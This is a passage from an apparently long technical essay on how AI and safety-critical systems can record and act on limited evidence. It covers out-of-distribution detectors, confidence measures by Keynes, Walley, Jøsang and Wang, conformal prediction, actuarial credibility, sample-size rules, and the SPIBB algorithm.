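The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. When the instructions stated a penalty of three or nine points, every model without the check scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. The scoring creates the same incentive to guess for the newer models that have since replaced these four.

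A consistency check catches only errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so it misses a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, a driving system that misjudges flooded roads may well make the same mistake on a second attempt at the same road.

Abstention also loses correct answers, even when the scores are well calibrated. A model that gives every answer a score of 75% and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which answers to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a more realistic model that was well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% required discarding 52% of its correct answers.

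### Detecting unfamiliar cases

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that flags cases unlike the training data, so that the system can abstain or hand them over to a person. Most detectors use an existing classifier's final scores or its features, the numbers it computes internally to describe an input. They turn these into a single number that should be high for familiar cases and low for unfamiliar ones, and flag a case if its number falls below a threshold. The simplest detectors use the classifier's highest confidence score. Others measure how far the case's features are from those of the training cases.

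Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar cases, which means false alarms on the other 5%. That may sound strict, but unfamiliar cases can be very rare. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of them. Out of a million cases:

| | Cases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or 1 in 527. The operator with 1,000 cases a day would get about 50 alarms a day, but only one correct alarm every ten or eleven days. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

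Whether such a detector is useful depends on what the system does after an alarm. If an alarm makes a car slow down slightly, responding to every alarm is worthwhile as long as the harm prevented in an unfamiliar case is more than about 530 times the harm of slowing down unnecessarily. Calling a human operator 50 times a day is harder to justify, and people may start to ignore the alarms. Requiring two detectors to agree would make 1 alarm in 29 correct if their errors were independent. But two detectors that use the same classifier's features are likely to make the same mistakes, which is the problem Butler and Finelli found with duplicate software.

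### How well detectors work

The detector in this calculation is also better than most. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on classifiers for ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one strong classifier, EVA02-L, the next table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detectors accepted as familiar when they accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

| Set of unfamiliar images | Missed |
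|---|---|
| Plants | 1% |
| Cleaned samples from 11 older sets | 12% |
| NINCO | 17% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 19% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65% |

Each figure comes from whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that set. An operator has to choose a detector without knowing which will do best, so results in use would probably be worse.

The last set is hard because its images come from ImageNet itself, where people had mistakenly assigned them to one of the 1,000 classes. One image labeled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a striped freshwater fish. After a careful review, Rozumnyi and colleagues kept 655 images that clearly belonged to none of the 1,000 classes. Across eight classifiers of this type, the best detector for each missed 64% to 80% of the images. Distance-based detectors had the lowest miss rate for six of the eight, but not by much.

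Another approach uses models trained on images and text together, which can measure how well a photograph matches a phrase. A developer can add the names of things outside the 1,000 classes and check whether the photograph matches one of those names better than any of the classes. With names generated by a language model, the best combination missed 51% of the images. With the correct names of the objects in the test, it missed 6%. The models could therefore tell most of the unfamiliar objects from the familiar ones if somebody had listed the unfamiliar ones in advance, but an operator cannot list things they have never thought of, such as flooded roads.

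Results can also vary greatly from one classifier to another. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports that the SCALE detector missed, on average, 36% of unfamiliar images with one small network and 99% with another. A detector that raised alarms at random would miss 95%. Progress on hard images has been gradual. *RankOOD* (2025), which compared 34 methods, reduced the miss rate on one set of similar-looking images by 4.3% relative to the strongest earlier method.

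Even a perfect detector of this kind would raise no alarm for a rare case that looks familiar. If the training data included four flooded roads, for example, a fifth would not trigger the detector, although four examples may be too few for the system to learn how to handle one.

### What a detector can learn in principle

The developer of a detector for unfamiliar cases has examples of familiar cases but not of the unfamiliar ones the detector will meet. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm can learn from such data and come as close as desired to the best possible detector. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every possible kind of unfamiliar case if familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. Some of their impossibility results hold even without overlap. They conclude that developers should not expect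 one detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens one of these results. Knowing only that familiar and unfamiliar cases never coincide is not enough for an algorithm to learn to tell them apart, even if it can request as many examples as it likes and use any rule to separate them. However many familiar cases it has seen, unfamiliar ones may lie in the gaps between them.

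They also found conditions under which learning is possible. If every unfamiliar case lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and raise an alarm for the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. If that region is also limited in size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

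That number may be impractically large. If the familiar region is ten times as wide as τ in each of 20 dimensions, dividing it into cells of width τ gives 10²⁰ cells, and a detector with no other information might need an example in most of them. Practical detectors do better because real images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and because a good classifier's features place similar objects close together. But the developer still has to assume that the features separate dangerous unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. A developer can test that assumption for flooded roads by photographing some, but can't do the same for a class that nobody has thought of.

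## How can a belief record how much evidence supports it?

Nobody can list every unfamiliar situation in advance, but an operator can track how much evidence supports each belief about a system. Suppose the system has handled 9 of 10 flooded roads and 900 of 1,000 roadworks correctly. The observed success rate is 90% for both, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 99.7% for flooded roads and from 88% to 92% for roadworks. An operator who records only "90%" for each has no record that the flooded-road estimate is much less certain.

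### Probability and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes used the term "weight of evidence" for the total amount of relevant evidence, both favourable and unfavourable. Probability depends on the balance between the two. A failure on the eleventh flooded road would lower the probability of success and a correct response would raise it, but either would add weight.

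Keynes denied that a probability with more weight, meaning more evidence behind it, is more likely to be right. In his view a probability measures how strongly the given evidence supports a conclusion, and it can be just as accurate with ten cases as with a thousand. He also distinguished more weight from a smaller margin of error, although the two usually go together. Suppose an operator starts with a uniform prior and the system handles 36 flooded roads without a failure. The posterior distribution of the failure rate then has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. If the system fails on the 37th road, the operator has more evidence, but the standard deviation rises to 3.5 points.

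Keynes was not sure that weight mattered much in practice. He thought that people who know little should often learn more before they act, but he found no principle for deciding when they should stop and act. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that he returned to the idea in a footnote to his *General Theory*, which separates "very uncertain" from "very improbable" and refers back to his chapter on weight. Peden writes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (2018) that there is still no accepted way to measure weight, and defends a proposal to measure it by how imprecise the probability is, given the evidence.

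### How far new evidence would move a belief

A belief is resilient if new evidence would barely change it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the idea in the 1970s, and James Joyce later argued that the weight of evidence is usually reflected in this kind of stability. One more failure would lower the observed success rate from 90% to 82% for flooded roads, but only to 89.9% for roadworks. Ten failures in a row would lower it to 45% for flooded roads and 89.1% for roadworks.

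Resilience partly answers Keynes's question about when to stop collecting evidence. Suppose the operator sends cars on a detour whenever the estimated success rate is below 88%, and uses the observed rate as the estimate. One more trial on a flooded road could change the decision, because a failure would lower the estimate to 82%, but one more trial at roadworks could not, so there is no reason to run it. In general, more evidence is worth collecting if it might change a decision and the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

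But a belief can also be resilient because the person who holds it is stubborn. An engineer whose prior counts as much as a million imaginary successes will barely change her estimate after ten real failures. Judging how much evidence supports a belief therefore requires checking whether its stability comes from data or from the prior.

A model's confidence score also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A score of 50% may reflect a known chance, or it may reflect ignorance, as with the coin that nobody has tossed. A score of 99% may rest on thousands of examples of dry roads, or it may result from the model's mathematical form, as with the near-certain "lorry" score for a 30-metre object.

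### Four formal measures

The most familiar way to record how much evidence supports a belief about a success rate is to keep the whole Beta distribution, not just its mean. With a uniform prior, r successes in n cases give a distribution whose standard deviation is roughly √(f(1 − f)/n), where f = r/n is the observed success rate.

A Beta distribution still requires a choice of prior. The mathematician Peter Walley avoided having to pick one by using many at once. In the imprecise Dirichlet model of Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, every prior is worth the same number of imaginary cases, s, but the share of successes among them can be anything from none to all. The probability that the next case is a success then lies between

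r/(n + s) and (r + s)/(n + s).

With no data, this interval runs from 0 to 1. Its width, s/(n + s), shrinks as cases accumulate.

The scheme in Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2013) divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1:

b = r/(n + W), d = (n − r)/(n + W), u = W/(n + W).

The base rate a is the probability of success without evidence. It sets how much of the uncertainty u is added to the belief b, so the estimated probability of success is b + au. For 9 successes in 10 cases, with W = 2 and a = 1/2, belief is 75%, disbelief 8%, uncertainty 17% and the estimate 83%. Jøsang calls an opinion with no uncertainty "dogmatic", because justifying it would take an infinite amount of evidence.

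Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines confidence as

n/(n + k),

for use in a reasoning program called NARS that never stops receiving new evidence. The constant k is the amount of new evidence that counts as the near future, so confidence is the share of the evidence available by then that the program already has. It starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. NARS reserves a confidence of exactly 1 for definitions and mathematics, which observations cannot revise. Actuaries use the same fraction to decide how much to trust a customer's own claims record.

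| Successes | Standard deviation of Beta distribution | Walley's interval (s = 2) | Jøsang's uncertainty (W = 2) | Wang's confidence (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 10.3 points | 75.0% to 91.7% | 16.7% | 90.9% |
| 36 of 36 | 2.6 points | 94.7% to 100% | 5.3% | 97.3% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.95 points | 89.8% to 90.0% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

The last three columns contain the same information. If s, W and k were equal, the width of Walley's interval would equal Jøsang's uncertainty, and Wang's confidence would be 1 minus that figure.

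None of these three is a margin of error. Walley's interval shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior, while Wang interprets it as the range in which the observed frequency must stay until k more units of evidence arrive. For 900 successes in 1,000 cases, Walley's interval is only 0.2 percentage points wide, while the 95% interval is nearly 4 points wide. With a uniform prior, the true success rate has only about an 8% chance of lying within Walley's interval. A confidence of 97.3% after 36 flooded roads is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%, the 95% upper bound.

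### What the constants assume

The data do not determine s, W or k. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley suggested a value of s between 1 and 2. For events with two outcomes, the Jeffreys prior has s = 1 and the uniform prior has s = 2. Jøsang sets W to 2 because this gives a uniform prior when the base rate is one half. Wang uses k = 1 by default but thinks no value is best, and calls k a "personality parameter" because a larger k makes a system more cautious. For the 36 flooded roads, raising k from 1 to 100 would lower the confidence from 97% to 26%.

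These conventional values may be too small for rare failures. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies failures in which one cause disables several components at once. It concludes that with s = 2, Walley's model lowers its upper bound on the probability of failure too quickly when no failures have been observed. After 36 flooded roads without a failure, for example, the upper bound for the next one is 5.3%. An assessor who thinks that bound is too low can raise it by choosing a larger s.

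The same work supports using a range of values for s when the assessor has real prior knowledge. Suppose engineers expect a success rate between 95% and 99%, and the system then succeeds in only 5 of 10 trials. With s fixed at 10, the interval for the chance of success on the next trial is 72.5% to 74.5%, which is narrow even though the result contradicts the engineers' expectation. If s can be anything from 1 to 10, the interval is 54% to 74.5%, and the engineers can see the conflict from its width.

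All four measures also assume that n counts equal and independent pieces of evidence. If the 36 flooded roads came from four storms, and the system handled all the roads in each storm the same way, n should be 4. Jøsang's uncertainty then rises from 5% to 33%, and Wang's confidence falls from 97% to 80%. NARS checks whether two beliefs share evidence before it adds their counts. If they do, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence instead of combining the two, to avoid counting the same observation twice.

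### Is one probability enough?

Many Bayesians think a single precise probability is enough. Wang summarizes their argument as saying that uncertainty, whatever its cause, matters only through its effect on choices, and that a probability for each outcome is enough to choose between options.

Wang replies that a single probability does not determine how the belief should change. To combine "90%" with a new observation, the operator has to know whether 10 or 1,000 cases support it. But a Bayesian who keeps the whole Beta distribution has this information and can still use its mean as the single probability for decisions. Wang objects that such a distribution is a probability about a probability. It presupposes a true success rate, and someone could ask how certain the distribution itself is, and so on without end. Wang's measure needs no further level, because the present confidence c determines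 the confidence after k more units of evidence, which is 1/(2 − c).

This objection is stronger for NARS, which reasons about almost anything, than for a fixed software version on flooded roads. For the fixed version, it is reasonable to assume a stable success rate, and the Beta distribution gives both a probability to use in the decision and a record of how much evidence supports it. If the software or the roads change, there may be no single true rate to estimate.

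The disagreement is greater when there is no evidence at all. *Second-order Confidence in Supervaluationism* (Karge, 2023) discusses Wilcox's argument for the principle of indifference, which spreads belief evenly over the possibilities, and against wide intervals. A probability of one half helps the operator decide whether the car should cross its first flooded road, but an interval from 0 to 1 doesn't.

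Starting out indifferent between the possibilities gives an answer that depends on how they are listed. Walley's example is a bag of marbles of unknown colours, from which six draws have produced one red. If the list is "red" and "not red", a uniform prior gives a probability of 25% that the next marble is red. If the list has ten colours, the probability is 12.5%. Walley's model with s = 2 gives a range of 12.5% to 37.5% for either list. This consistency is an advantage for an operator who keeps adding new event classes.

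*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) describes Walley's proof that if beliefs must treat the possibilities symmetrically and must not depend on how someone lists them, the only consistent starting point is an interval from 0 to 1 for every event that is neither certain nor impossible. No single distribution can express this. But complete ignorance allows all possible priors, including some that assign certainty to success and others that assign certainty to failure, and no record of both successes and failures can bring these together gradually. Walley's model therefore limits every prior to the weight of s imaginary cases, so the interval starts at 0 to 1 but can still shrink.

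The choice between these approaches matters a good deal after ten cases but makes almost no difference after 1,000. An operator who reports Walley's interval next to a single probability shows others how much of the answer comes from the prior.

### Do learned models report their ignorance?

A neural network doesn't store a count n of the training examples for each kind of input. Millions of examples jointly shape its parameters, so developers have to estimate how much evidence supports a prediction in some other way.

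An ensemble is a group of models, often five or ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If every network gives a case a score of 50%, their agreement suggests that the outcome is a matter of chance. If half give it 99% and half give it 1%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the data were insufficient to determine the answer. Developers can measure this disagreement by computing the entropy (a standard measure of unpredictability) of the average score and subtracting the average entropy of the individual scores. The difference is 0 bits when all the networks give 50%, and about 0.92 bits out of a possible 1 when they split evenly between 99% and 1%.

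Disagreement between networks is good evidence that their training data didn't determine the answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it did, because networks with the same design and training data may extrapolate in the same way. In the example of cars and lorries, 97.7% of the plausible slopes would lead a network to label a very long object a lorry. If the slopes of five networks were drawn independently from all the plausible ones, all five networks would choose "lorry" 89% of the time, although none had seen such an object.

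Evidential deep learning is an attempt to get a count of evidence from a single network. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which developers convert into a Dirichlet distribution (the Beta distribution extended to more than two classes) and an uncertainty like Jøsang's. This is difficult because training examples include the right answer but not the right amount of evidence, so the network has to learn the amount from the training penalty.

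A common penalty is the average squared error. Suppose a certain kind of case succeeds in a fraction f of the training examples, and the network reports a Beta distribution with mean m and total count S. The penalty is then

f(1 − f) + (f − m)² + m(1 − m)/(S + 1).

The first term is fixed, and the second is zero when m equals f. The third shrinks as S grows, so the network does best by reporting as much evidence as it can. The formula doesn't include the actual number of examples, so the ideal report is the same for 9 successes in 10 as for 900 in 1,000, because f is 0.9 in both cases.

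Developers usually add a second penalty for reporting too much evidence, which keeps S finite. But if this penalty is also averaged over the training cases, the best value of S depends on the penalty's chosen strength and still not on the number of examples. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made a similar criticism of the method in 2022. Evidential networks can still be useful for flagging strange inputs, especially if their training includes some, but an operator should not read the reported evidence as a count of relevant cases.

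*Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* proposes prompts that ask a language model how unsure it is about its own probabilities as well as about the answer. The model can then state an interval, which can express ignorance in a way that a single percentage can't. But developers still have to check the interval against outcomes, like any other confidence score, because it is also an output of the model.

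### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns each of a model's predictions into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that doesn't rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. The developer sets aside n calibration cases not used in training. For each one, the developer computes a misfit, which measures how badly the model's score fitted the right answer, for example 1 minus the score for that answer. For a guarantee of 1 − α, the threshold is the misfit ranked (n + 1)(1 − α) from the lowest, with the rank rounded up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose misfit is no higher than the threshold.

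The guarantee assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The misfit of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so the set includes the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets.

A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 calibration cases. With 999 cases, the threshold is the 999th smallest misfit (1,000 × 0.999 = 999), which is also the largest. With 998, the rank is 999 × 0.999 = 998.001, which rounds up to 999. There are only 998 misfits, so the only safe set is the one that contains every possible answer. In general, n cases can support a useful guarantee of at most n/(n + 1), which equals Wang's confidence with k = 1.

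Even 999 cases don't guarantee the stated coverage, because the percentage is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The true coverage for the particular set in use has about a 5% chance of being below 99.7%, which is the rule of three again, with a miss rate of 3/999. A developer who uses the largest misfit as the threshold needs 2,995 cases to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99.9%.

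Like calibration, the guarantee is an average over future cases, so the prediction sets could leave out the right answer on every flooded road and still meet it. The developer can calibrate each class separately, but a 99.9% guarantee for flooded roads then requires 999 of them, which would take the operator about 274 years to collect. A 95% guarantee requires only 19, which would take about five years.

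### Separate evidence for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses a separate opinion in subjective logic for each driving situation, such as rain at night. It tests the method on a detector for people and vehicles in photographs taken from cars. The next table gives the results for people.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
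| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The combined record hides both the poor performance in fog and the lack of data about it. Herd and colleagues also calculate an overall opinion that weights each situation by how often it occurs. Its estimate is again 65.3%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the combined record, because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they occur.

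The method gives cautious estimates when counts are very small. The test set contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The observed detection rate is therefore 0%, but the estimate is 33%, with an uncertainty of 67%. The prior visibly affects this estimate and the one for people in fog at dawn or dusk, which rises from 22% to 28% when the base rate changes from 0.1 to 0.9. For clear days, the same change moves the estimate by 0.04 percentage points.

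The 22 observations from foggy dawns already support the conclusion that the detector performs worse in those conditions, though Herd and colleagues treat them mainly as a case for more testing. If the detector were as good there as elsewhere, the chance of it finding five or fewer of 22 people would be about 1 in 18,000, assuming that the detections were independent. They may not be, since several people can appear in the same photograph, and in that case the uncertainty of 8.3% is too low. Either way, a developer has good reason to restrict the detector's use in fog now and measure its exact performance later.

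Sometimes the system cannot tell which situation it is in. If it gives an 80% probability to rain and 20% to dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the count of failures in rain and 0.2 to the count in dry weather. Assigning results to the wrong situation can do the most harm where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawns, the estimate for foggy dawns rose noticeably, because there were only 22 real foggy-dawn observations to dilute them.

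Dividing the record also shows a limit of using counts to measure weight. Keynes held that weight increases when someone can move from a broad class of cases to a narrower one within it, because knowing that there is fog is relevant evidence. Yet moving from all situations to foggy dawns reduces the count from 24,650 to 22. No formula based on n alone can determine how to balance the greater relevance of the narrow record against its smaller size.

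The trade-off gets worse with more divisions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and standing water, define more than a million situations. Over ten years, the system that handles 1,000 cases a day would encounter each situation three or four times on average, and the prior would dominate most estimates. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, in which estimates for related situations draw on some of the same evidence.

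## When is a minimum number of observations justified?

People who record how much evidence supports a belief must still decide when that evidence is enough to act on. A common rule is to require a minimum number of observations before anyone acts on the belief or holds it with high confidence. A sound minimum follows from how large an error is tolerable, how likely a larger error is allowed to be, and how much harm acting wrongly would do.

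### From tolerable error to a number

The simplest derivation uses an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If n independent cases each succeed with the same probability, the chance that the observed success rate misses the true one by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerable chance δ gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the required number of observations, n, is ln 40 / 0.005, or 738. Halving the tolerable error quadruples n to 2,952. Keeping the error at 0.05 but cutting the chance of exceeding it to 0.1% about doubles n, to 1,521.

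A margin of error of 0.05 may be acceptable when the true rate is near one half, but it is useless for an event that occurs once in 100,000 cases. A record of 738 cases has a 99.3% chance of containing no such event. An estimate of 4% would be 4,000 times the true rate and still fall within the margin.

Reducing ε to a fifth of the true rate doesn't help much, because the formula then requires 461 billion cases, or 1.3 million years at 1,000 cases a day. The requirement is this large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes as variable as a coin toss, and rare events vary far less in absolute terms. The earlier rule of 96 events for a 20% margin requires 9.6 million cases, or 26 years. The minimum for a rare event should therefore be set as a number of events rather than a number of cases.

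The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a failed attempt to cross a flooded road is as bad as 1,000 detours. Crossing is worthwhile only if it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, and 95% confidence in that takes 2,995 crossings without a failure. If the water is shallow and a failure is only as bad as 20 detours, the limit is 1 in 20 and 59 crossings without a failure are enough. An operator who can't easily reverse the decision may want 99.9% confidence, which raises the number of crossings needed in the first case from 2,995 to 6,905.

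### Insurance and the 1,082 claims

Insurers have to decide when a group of customers has made enough claims for its own record to set its premium. Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, describes the usual standard for "full credibility", a 90% chance that the observed claim rate is within 5% of the true one. If claims are independent and average N in number, their standard deviation is about √N. About 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so the standard requires

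1.645√N = 0.05N, which gives N = (1.645 / 0.05)² = 1,082.

The error here is measured as a percentage of the claim rate, so the same number of claims is enough for both rare and fairly common events. When events are rarer, it takes more customers to produce that many claims.

A group with n claims, fewer than 1,082, gets partial credibility. Its own rate receives a weight of

Z = √(n / 1,082),

and a prior rate, such as the industry average, receives the rest. With 271 claims, Z is about one half. The textbook chapter OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains the square root. The variance of an average over n claims is proportional to 1/n, and multiplying the average by Z multiplies its variance by n/1,082. The result is proportional to 1/1,082 whatever n is, so small groups add no more chance variation to premiums than a group that just meets the full standard.

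The 90% probability and 5% margin are arbitrary, which Atkinson lists among the method's weaknesses. Requiring a 98% chance of being within 1% would raise the minimum to about 54,000 claims, which few groups could meet. Counting claims can also overstate the evidence when claims differ in size. In Atkinson's example, a life insurer's 273 deaths give the death rate per policy a weight of 51%, but the rate per dollar insured only 38%, because a few large policies strongly affect the total.

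US pension law turns the standard into a legal threshold. A pension plan that wants to use its own death rates instead of the standard table needs approval from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Plan-specific substitute mortality tables used to determine present value* sets full credibility at 1,082 deaths, multiplied by a factor that allows for unequal pensions. A plan's own record gets no weight below 100 deaths, and a weight of 30% at 100 if all the pensions are equal. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 202552041* (2025) mentions a plan that had 91 deaths among its male members in five years and had to use the standard table. With nine more deaths, an increase of about a tenth, its own record would have had a weight of about 30%.

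### Ten events per variable

Medical researchers use a different minimum when they fit a model that uses, say, age and blood pressure to predict a patient's risk of dying. A model with many predictors and few events (patients who had the outcome) tends to overfit, meaning it learns accidental features of its data and makes predictions that are too extreme for new patients. The traditional safeguard is to have at least ten events per predictor, so a model with 20 predictors needs at least 200 patients who had the outcome.

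Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, found weak support for requiring at least ten events per variable. Of three well-known simulation studies, one supported the rule, one found serious problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and one found that problems could persist above ten. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers had used different ways to exclude data sets in which the predictors perfectly separate patients with the outcome from those without it. The standard method has no finite estimate for such data sets.

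Van Smeden and colleagues ran 465 scenarios, with 10,000 simulated data sets in each. In the scenarios with six to ten events per variable, the standard estimates were on average 8.4% too extreme. Firth's correction, a form of the penalised likelihood that Allison recommends, reduced this to 0.4%. The bias declined smoothly as the number of events per variable increased, with no sudden improvement at ten.

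Riley, Snell and colleagues, in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replace the rule with a calculation. Their main criterion uses a shrinkage factor S, the number by which a researcher should multiply the estimated effects to correct for overfitting. They want S to be at least 0.9, so that the correction is small. For a model with p parameters, the required number of patients is

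n = p / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)],

where R² measures how well the researcher expects the model to fit new patients. With 20 parameters and an R² of 0.1, this gives 1,698 patients. If 10% of them have the outcome, the study has 8.5 events per parameter, and if 30% do, it has 25.5. In two real examples, the minimum was 4.8 events per parameter for diagnosing Chagas disease and 23 for predicting recurrent blood clots.

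Riley and colleagues add two criteria: the model should fit new patients nearly as well as the original ones, and the study should estimate the overall risk precisely. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of burst appendixes in children, applied all three criteria to its 142 patients. The first two required 71 and 79 patients, but the third required 237 to estimate the overall risk within 5 percentage points. For an outcome that affects one patient in 100,000, that margin would require almost no patients, so the other criteria would have to set the minimum.

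The ratio of observations to parameters depends heavily on what researchers count. The same study had 27 events and three parameters, or nine events per parameter, but the researchers had chosen one predictor from four candidates after seeing the data. Counting all four candidates lowers the ratio to 4.5. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per variable rather than ten events. It had 115 patients but only 18 events, about three for each variable in its model, and the researchers present the model as exploratory.

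A study can meet one rule for minimum sample size and fail another. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* found that 69 of 94 studies fell short of the minimum calculated with Riley and colleagues' method. The ten-event rule would have led to a different conclusion for 12 of the 94.

Newer methods also give different minimums. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared several on the same problem, a ten-predictor model of an outcome that affects 6.3% of patients. For logistic regression, the minimum ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients, partly because the methods had different targets. Two programs with the same target still gave 940 and 3,510. Machine-learning models needed five to ten times as much data on average.

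### What to do below the minimum

Anyone who sets a minimum count also has to specify what the system does before reaching it. Two algorithms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, handle this period in opposite ways. Both count how often the program takes each action in each kind of situation (a state-action pair), such as crossing shallow water slowly.

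R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, treats a state-action pair as unknown until the program has tried it m times. Until then, the program assumes that the pair leads to the largest possible reward, which gives it a reason to try the action. After m tries, it uses the observed results instead. With a large enough m, the program will very probably act almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. This is a sensible way to learn a board game, but it would be dangerous in a car, which with m set to 36 would seek out flooded roads until it had driven into them 36 times.

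*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes SPIBB, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. It starts from an existing policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the records contain fewer than a minimum number of observations of an action in a situation, SPIBB copies the existing policy's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability in that situation to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value. It then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing.

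Suppose a fleet has records of 1,000 flooded roads. Its existing policy took a detour 600 times, crossed slowly 390 times and crossed fast 10 times. All ten fast crossings succeeded, but a manoeuvre that fails one time in five has an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. An ordinary learning algorithm might still cross fast every time, because that option has the best record. With a minimum of 20 observations, SPIBB keeps fast crossings at the existing policy's 1% and gives the other 99% to either the detour or the slow crossing.

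Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result on how many observations would be enough if every pair had that many. For X situations and A actions, the number is

N = [8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2XA·2^X / δ).

V is the largest possible total reward, ζ is the tolerable loss, δ is the tolerable chance of a larger loss, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. As in Hoeffding's formula, the required count grows with 1/ζ² but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Laroche and colleagues prove that a similar guarantee holds when some pairs have too few observations, if the algorithm copies the existing policy for those pairs. With high probability, the new policy is then at most slightly worse than the old one.

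The test used a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, each of which goes in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The existing policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. With a tolerable loss of 0.1, a 5% chance of exceeding it and a γ of 0.95, the formula requires about 8.2 million observations of every pair of square and move. The experiments used minimums as low as 5 and 20. With a minimum of 20, the theorem allows a loss of more than 100, although no policy can score above 1, so only the experiments support minimums this small.

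That experimental case is fairly strong. Over 100,000 repetitions, an ordinary algorithm improved on the existing policy on average, but its worst 1% of runs did far worse than that policy, sometimes even with large data sets. The existing policy took some actions so rarely that the records contained them only once or twice, and the algorithm relied on the ones that happened to turn out well. SPIBB almost always matched or beat the existing policy, even in its worst 1% of runs. With a minimum of 20 observations, it still came close to the best possible score when it had plenty of data.

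Exact counts are of little use when a system takes camera images as input, because no two images are identical. *Deep SPI* (2025) makes this point about count-based guarantees in general. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues therefore added up how similar each recorded situation was to the current one. An ordinary neural-network learner made the existing policy significantly worse, while SPIBB improved the average result with any minimum of 1 or more. SPIBB also improved the worst tenth of runs when the minimum was 8 or more.

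SPIBB is only as safe as the policy it copies. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies the rule to children on machines that do the work of the heart and lungs. If no action has enough data, the program follows the clinicians' existing practice. That is a reasonable default, but an operator whose cars already drive through floods has no such default.

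### Fixed cut-offs and gradual trust

A fixed cut-off discards information. A cut-off of 20, for example, treats 19 observations like none and 20 like thousands. Shrinkage avoids this by pulling an estimate towards a default, less strongly as observations accumulate. Actuaries do this by giving the observed average a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations. Wang's measure of confidence has the same formula. In the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann's 1967 version, k is the average variance within groups divided by the variance between them, so the data determine it.

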